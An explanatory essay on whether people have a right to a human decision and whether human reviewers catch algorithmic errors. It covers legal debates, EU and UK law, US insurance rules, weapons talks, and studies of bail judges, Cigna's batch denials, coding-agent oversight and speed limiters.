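The value of recognition is harder to judge if the machine makes fewer mistakes. In an invented example, judges wrongly jail 80 of every 1,000 people awaiting trial, and a program wrongly jails 50. Insisting on judges gives all 1,000 people a human decision but wrongly jails 30 more of them. Susienka accepts that a society might sometimes reasonably choose the machine. She also wouldn't stop a defendant from choosing it, for instance because the courts have a history of bias against people like him. She wants public debate to settle which decisions to reserve for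 humans, and expects most of those decisions to be about liberty, health and relationships.

### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) concludes that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, although Susienka cites him as a supporter of such a right. He considers decisions in which the state gives people benefits or uses its power against them.

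Huq points out that people are involved in the decisions of all current systems, because somebody chose each system's goal and data. They would all therefore already satisfy a right to "some human involvement." The right would add protection only if it required a person to consider the case after the machine has classified someone.

Catherine Taylor's story, which Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, seems to show why people need a human decision. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

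Huq replies that people whom the system refused correctly will appeal too. Whether someone appeals may depend more on their wealth and education than on the strength of their case, and a human reviewer can't always tell an honest applicant from a dishonest one. Suppose a housing office refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 appeal, including 20 of those wrongly refused. If the reviewer judges 80% of each group correctly, she corrects 16 wrongful refusals but also approves 36 people who don't qualify, so the total number of mistakes rises from 50 to 70.

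These invented figures show that Huq's worry is realistic, but not that the appeals are a bad idea. With appeals, the office wrongly refuses 34 people instead of 50. Leaving aside running costs, the appeals are worth having if leaving a qualified family without help is more than two and a quarter times as bad as helping an unqualified one. Huq is right that somebody has to count both kinds of mistake, since a home that goes to someone like Elizabeth may be one that someone like Catherine doesn't get.

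Huq also gives an example of people getting more discretion. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm, were no longer binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. He acknowledges that a difference between two sentences doesn't by itself prove that either is wrong. But it is hard to see why a defendant's dignity would be better served if his sentence depended more on which judge he got.

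On dignity, Huq argues that a human decision can be more humiliating than an automated one. A person claiming welfare may have to describe her failings to a stranger who dislikes her, and she might prefer a program that doesn't judge her. This is plausible for some people, but others would want to talk to somebody, so the argument supports giving claimants a choice, which Susienka could accept.

Susienka and Huq disagree more directly about statistics. Susienka says she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people with the same postcode. Huq replies that governments already rely on facts about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and he sees no obvious objection to using such facts to predict what one person will do. He is more cautious about using them to decide what somebody has already done. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths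 of the time. Its owner, who is out, bets that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is actually showing. Similarly, statistics might help a court predict who will miss a hearing, but they are a poor basis for finding that a particular man stole a car.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. The system would have to use sound data, meet the industry's normal standards and respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* explains that a review should therefore look at how well the tool performs overall,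 as well as at single cases.

Robodebt supports both sides. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts while officials kept pursuing the rest, as Huq would expect when review is limited to single cases. But those appeals also exposed the fault. And someone in Taylor's position needs a home now, so an audit that improves the background check next year won't be enough.

Huq also makes an exception for decisions with an ethical element, which he thinks machines shouldn't make. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about humans involve special moral and emotional considerations, and that relying on numbers changes the nature of the decision. If they are right, Huq's exception could cover most of what worries Susienka. For example, even if a machine could predict perfectly whether a tenant will pay next month's rent, whether to evict her when she has a newborn baby would still be a moral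 question. Many official decisions involve both a prediction and a moral question, so a sensible rule might let a machine make the prediction and require a person to decide what to do about it.

### Article 22 and the rubber stamp

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing the florist her loan would normally count.

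An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. In these cases, she can request a human review, but Article 22 doesn't entitle her to a human decision from the start. Tech Policy Press's *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

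The word "solely" creates a bigger problem, because if a banker approves each refusal, the bank can say that a person made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp the results.

One of Wagner's examples is software that picks out airline passengers for police to search. In theory, officers can ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks they nearly always follow them, partly because the police use the searches to test whether the software works. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while the developers aren't. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the system, so his account is better evidence of how such a job can work than of how often officers disagree with the software.

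To identify quasi-automation, Wagner would look at how much time, training, support and information the reviewer has. He would also ask whether the system was designed to serve her or she has to adapt to it, how much of the blame she would bear, and whether she has the authority to change decisions and regularly uses it. The florist's banker, who has two minutes and an unexplained score, would do badly on these criteria.

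How often a reviewer overrules the system is the least reliable of these signs. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer will overrule it only 1% of the time. A reviewer who never reads the files will overrule it about as rarely, so the override rate means little without the system's error rate.

European data protection regulators had already tried to close the loophole in 2017. In guidance that Wagner quotes, they said human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and the overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

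### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further on 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the details and weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

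The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would lack proper protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

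So Article 22 can now apply even when a banker signs the decision. If the florist's bank had bought her score from an agency and almost always refused people with low scores, the agency would need one of the three exceptions. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which organisations must obey even if nobody complains.

The judgment doesn't set a threshold for "strongly". A bank that also studies the florist's accounts, and sometimes lends to people with low scores, may still fall outside Article 22. The case involved a score from an outside company, but the court's focus on what actually determines the result seems just as relevant to a bank's own software.

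In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile phone customer who had failed an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, in a form they can understand, so giving them a complicated formula isn't enough.

### Has Article 22 changed?

Article 22 had not been amended as of November 2026, but a change was under discussion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. The Commission's text would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

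Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation simply because it had designed its service that way. Domínguez de Olazábal works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, but the concern follows fairly directly from the wording. A bank could nearly always employ someone to read loan applications, so under a strict test it would struggle to show that full automation was necessary. The proposal would remove that difficulty, though the florist could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

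National governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree their own position.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 gives rights to the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the organisations that build and use "high-risk" systems. Its Article 14 is a prominent example of the human oversight rules surveyed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021).

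As passed in 2024, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
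- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, which would help the florist's banker.

But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a human on the loop can be enough. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will resist it.

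These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Software for hiring, education, credit or policing | 2 December 2027 |
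| Systems built into regulated products | Safety software in medical devices or lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions companies against treating the delay as a general pause in AI regulation. But the Omnibus does lighten some other duties. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission can also limit requirements, including those on oversight, for AI in regulated products where other product laws give equal protection.

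Systems first sold or put into use before the relevant date get a further exemption. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same type and model sold later. If a company launches a hiring program in November 2027, an employer could buy a new copy in 2031 and the oversight rules still wouldn't apply, as long as the design hadn't changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

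The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products designed under the old rules, but it may also discourage them from improving those products. If a company redesigned its program to show recruiters why it had rejected an applicant, the change might be significant enough to trigger all the new duties. Most software gets frequent updates, so many products may not stay exempt for long, but the simplest and least well maintained ones could stay exempt for years.

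### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

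Under the regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, involvement is meaningful only if reviewers actively check a recommendation instead of routinely applying it. They should weigh it against all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. EU regulators said something similar in 2017, but the UK has put the basic test in the statute itself. The government can also make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count.

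The UK has a clearer rule than the EU against presenting an automated decision as a human one, but a British bank that fails the test faces fewer restrictions. The Act allows most solely automated decisions without requiring one of the three EU exceptions. The bank must still tell the florist about the decision and let her respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use particularly sensitive data, such as health records.

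One advantage of this is that a bank that can lawfully automate a loan decision has less reason to employ somebody just to approve whatever the software recommends, and could have that person review the refusals that customers contest instead. But this helps only customers who know they can object and are confident enough to do so, and Huq's point about who appeals applies here too.

### Doctors and insurance denials

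Some American states go further when health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, which insurers often do before agreeing to pay for it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and her doctor's recommendation. The software also can't rely only on data about a group of patients, which partly meets Susienka's objection to statistics.

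Texas's Senate Bill 815 bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

These laws require human involvement before a refusal takes effect, whereas a British customer may have to ask for it afterwards. They generally let insurers approve treatment automatically. Huq criticises one-sided review because it may correct wrongful refusals but lead to more wrongful approvals. Wrongful approvals are easier to accept here because an unnecessary scan costs the insurer money, and eventually its customers, while a patient wrongly refused cancer treatment may die.

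The laws still depend on what the clinician does. A doctor who signs denials without opening the files breaks the rules in California and Arizona, but a regulator would need records of her work to find out. State insurance laws also generally don't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those, so many American workers don't get this protection.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

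No treaty yet requires a human decision before a weapon kills somebody. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so those who use them must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add rules specific to autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

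Their latest conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted countries to finish negotiating a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

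The UN talks ended in a compromise. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains that the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

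Before the conference, the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In October, 163 states had also supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty could still allow a system that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval for each shot.

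Susienka leaves weapons out of her main argument because soldiers often have to act too fast to take back control, and because her concern is relationships like the one between a doctor and her patient. Huq doubts that there is a general right to a human decision, but he suggests that an army may carry out fewer drone strikes if a person has to take part in each one. He thinks this could justify requiring a human in the loop, provided that it did no serious damage to the war effort. Governments will probably disagree about that condition, because an army whose enemy has faster weapons will see any delay as a danger to its soldiers.

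## Can the people in the loop catch the machine's errors?

Lawmakers who require human oversight rely on people to notice and correct a machine's errors. To test that assumption, Green compared 41 policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms with research on how people behave when they use such systems. He concludes that people can't reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to adopt.

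The documents come from many countries, though ten of them concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorts them by what they ask for:

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Almost any human involvement gets around the rule |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision when a federal system has a high impact | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
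| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | What makes input meaningful either doesn't improve decisions or is very hard to achieve |

Green doubts the usual tests of meaningful human input. Judges already have the authority to disagree with an algorithm, but they often use that authority badly. Explanations meant to help people understand a system can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. People keep relying on a system even after they have been trained and explicitly told to check it. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

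### Why people miss errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow bad advice even when she has evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made this bias worse. The paper also describes the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make a mistake start to ignore its good advice too.

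Attention is another difficulty. In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't watch a screen on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Her other ironies concern what is left for people to do. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, so the operator gets the rest, which is often the hardest part, and she gets less practice at it than before. Imagine a loan officer who once decided forty applications a day and now sees only the five that the software can't classify. Those five are the strangest of the day, and she no longer sees the ordinary ones that taught her what a healthy business looks like. (The colonoscopy trials suggest that experienced people may keep a skill for longer than Bainbridge feared.)

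Green adds that organisations usually buy a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check its work. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Reviewers may also lack information or time. Tech Policy Press gives the example of content moderators, who see only the posts that the software sends them and so can't catch the ones it misses. Reviewing every decision properly would take so many people that a company would have little need for the software.

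Finally, people may follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's decision is presumably easier to defend when the algorithm recommended it.

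Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little.

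### When a second look adds errors

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case and reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. She corrects 30 errors but turns about 48 of the 950 correct decisions into wrong ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to about 68.

Her judgement isn't terrible, since she is twelve times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. But there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong decisions she reverses, and *k* the share of right decisions she reverses. She removes *eh* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*)*k*, so her review reduces errors only if

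*h*/*k* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

With an error rate of 5%, the ratio has to be above 19 for her review to help, and hers is 12. If she caught all 50 errors but still reversed 5% of the right decisions, about 48 errors would remain, barely fewer than with no review. She would do better to be more cautious about reversing decisions. If she still caught the same share of errors, her review would help once she reversed fewer than about 3.2% of the right decisions.

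The same reviewer can be a great help with a worse machine:

| System's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the system is wrong in about 77 cases per 1,000. As engineers improve a system, a reviewer who once made it safer can start to make it worse, even if she works exactly as before.

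The example also shows why it is dangerous to push reviewers to disagree more often. Some of the guidance in Green's survey treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. The reviewer in the example already overrides the system 78 times per 1,000 cases, and about 61% of her overrides are mistakes.

She could improve the result by checking fewer cases. If the software could pick out 100 doubtful cases that contained 30 of the 50 errors, and she reviewed only those, correcting and adding errors at the same rates as before, she would correct 18 errors and add about 4. That would leave about 36 errors.

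All this counts every error equally. If the errors she corrects are more than about 1.6 times as bad as those she adds, even the original review is worthwhile. That could easily be true if she mostly prevents wrongful detentions and occasionally releases someone who then misses a court date.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

The best field evidence on overrides comes from American bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

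A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested again, however well she chooses, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so they could estimate this from judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

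On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had similar demographics, politics and experience to their colleagues, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who were similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

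The weaker judges also let one case influence the next. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that they became less likely to release unrelated defendants after hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their likelihood of releasing a defendant fell, at most, by about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop.

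The measure of success is reasonable here because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, though arrests also depend on where the police look. However, a court couldn't give the power to override only to its six or so best judges, because the researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. The judges also worked under poor conditions. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The study can't show how they would have done with half an hour and a chance to question the defendant.

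### What the experiments show

Laboratory studies have had similar results. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes three tests that Green and colleagues proposed for people who use an algorithm's advice. They should predict more accurately with the advice than without it, correctly judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and treat people alike regardless of race or gender. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen found that risk scores helped members of the public make more accurate predictions. But participants were usually wrong about when to depart from the scores, and they used them in racially biased ways. Explanations didn't help, but having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice can help.

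Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

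The average combines opposite results. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54, but when the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, in two of which the software was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People and software may also confuse different birds, so each can correct the other.

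These experiments mostly predate generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, but a newer analysis by the same team covers it. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

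This confirms the main finding of 2024, but some details differ. The earlier analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, but in the new one, people improved more when the AI gave explanations. They may just have followed good advice more often, so this doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. Results in the new analysis were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the earlier experiments had fixed such a division in advance. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

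The agents could have misread papers, and the team checked only 30 at each stage. The analysis also leaves out work that hasn't been peer reviewed, so it lags behind the newest models. If those models outperform people by a wider margin, human corrections will probably help less often.

But we can learn little about emergencies from averages over ordinary cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails from catching its individual errors, and both from the harder goal of having the person and the machine together outperform either alone. Someone who can't improve the software's results on ordinary cases may still be worth keeping in the loop if she can take over when it fails.

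### 1.2 seconds per denial

Unlike the reviewers in these studies, some doctors at the health insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening the patients' files, according to a 2023 report by ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a computer system called PXDX that checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..."

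Internal records showed that doctors issued more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 20,000 hours.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it was necessary. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

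Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. The reporting shows that the signatures provided no medical check on the 300,000 denials, whatever the quality of the list, though it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna's process didn't give its doctors any evidence to overlook, so automation bias wasn't to blame. A former executive who helped design the process said that having doctors review each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that this would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Training the doctors to be more sceptical would have achieved little while the company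 saved money by not having them read files.

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system, as described, raised "some red flags". The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members in California then sued, arguing that the company had broken the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Time was also short in Cigna's other reviews. A later ProPublica article, reprinted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

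### Overseeing software agents

Software developers have more freedom to decide how carefully to check a machine. Many now use agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks with little help. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers described how they oversee these agents.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched it work. If it went wrong halfway, some found restarting easier than correcting it.

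Most of the checking came at the end, and it was hard. Agents produced a great deal of code, and developers found it slower to understand than their own. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still approved every line, because colleagues relied on him or her to know what the code did. Others used shortcuts:

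- They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Some of these are sensible, since a good set of tests can find errors that a tired reader would miss. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can get into both. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier, because developers are least able to spot mistakes there. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

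The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many errors got through. They also note that participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier not to watch the agents work. With longer tasks, a developer who checks the work only at the end may have far more to review and may not find a mistake until the agent has built hours of work on it.

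### The hotline staff who caught the errors

Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses records on the family to score each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

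The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong information, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and checked whether staff had noticed the errors. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

Staff had noticed many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Social workers visiting the families then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. The staff's suspicions therefore seem to have been right about the families' need for services, as well as consistent with the corrected scores.

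They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and still 57% of those the tool should not have marked. For lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates.

The workers did take the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones, and the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%.

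De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. Staff had information from the call that the tool lacked, and they had the access and time to look up the family's records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave only a score, and a summary of the evidence might have discouraged them from checking the records. The researchers couldn't test which of these factors mattered most, and they wonder whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

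The type of fault probably also made the errors easier to catch. The tool often counted a family's past contacts with the authorities as zero when the records showed otherwise, and a worker could see this by checking the records. A worker would have found it much harder to notice if the tool had given slightly too much weight to one fact in every case.

Green acknowledges this study but still thinks most of the evidence points the other way. The two can be reconciled by looking at what people knew. The hotline staff, the better bail judges and perhaps the people identifying birds all seem to have known something useful that the machine didn't. Cigna's doctors had no file in front of them, and the people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance. An official who sees only the machine's answer and the data it used has much less to contribute, unless she is better at the task than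 the machine.

### A false sense of security

Green also finds that requiring human oversight can protect a bad system from criticism. An agency can praise its algorithm as more accurate than people, then respond to complaints about its errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Austria's public employment service did this with a program that helps decide what support job seekers get, praising the program's precision but also describing it as only a "second opinion".

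In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system are mainly to blame, since even a careful detective could not have made it a good one.

He finds a deeper confusion in the Loomis case, where the court accepted the use of a risk score because the judge would have given the same sentence without it. A risk score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If the court wanted that benefit, it had to accept those changes and ask whether the score was accurate enough to justify them.

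These examples show officials using human oversight as a defence. They don't show how many agencies would have abandoned a faulty system if they couldn't have promised oversight, and Green doesn't try to measure that. Still, his first finding makes the second more worrying, because a promise of human review is misleading if nobody has checked that the reviewers can find the errors. Green would therefore require agencies to produce evidence that they can before adopting a system, as part of a wider public review.

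## Can harm be prevented while people keep the final say?

Having a person check a machine's decisions one at a time is only one way to keep people in charge, and often a poor one. Engineers can build barriers that people can override, or that act only when disaster is seconds away. In some systems, the machine sorts the cases and people decide them. Voters can also choose a barrier before it affects anyone. Berber suggested deciding domain by domain whether to automate, and each of these designs suits some domains better than others.

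### A limiter the driver can push through

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), which works out the speed limit from a camera, a digital map or both. The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* describes four versions, and carmakers can choose between them:

| Version | What happens above the limit | How the driver keeps speeding |
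|---|---|---|
| Sound | A symbol flashes, then the car beeps or speaks | She ignores it |
| Vibration | A symbol flashes, then the accelerator vibrates | She ignores it |
| Pedal pressure | The accelerator pushes back against her foot | She pushes slightly harder |
| Speed control | The car gently slows down | She presses the pedal a little further |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). At a steady speed just over the limit, the beep starts after six seconds, and at 30% over it starts after three. It must stop within five seconds to avoid annoying the driver too much. She can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. The regulation calls ISA a "best-effort" aid, because signs may be missing or vandalised, and leaves the driver responsible for her speed. Unlike Virginia's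 limiter, ISA generally can't record when she speeds.

Drivers can therefore still break the limit in an emergency, or whenever else they want to. What ISA makes harder is speeding without noticing.

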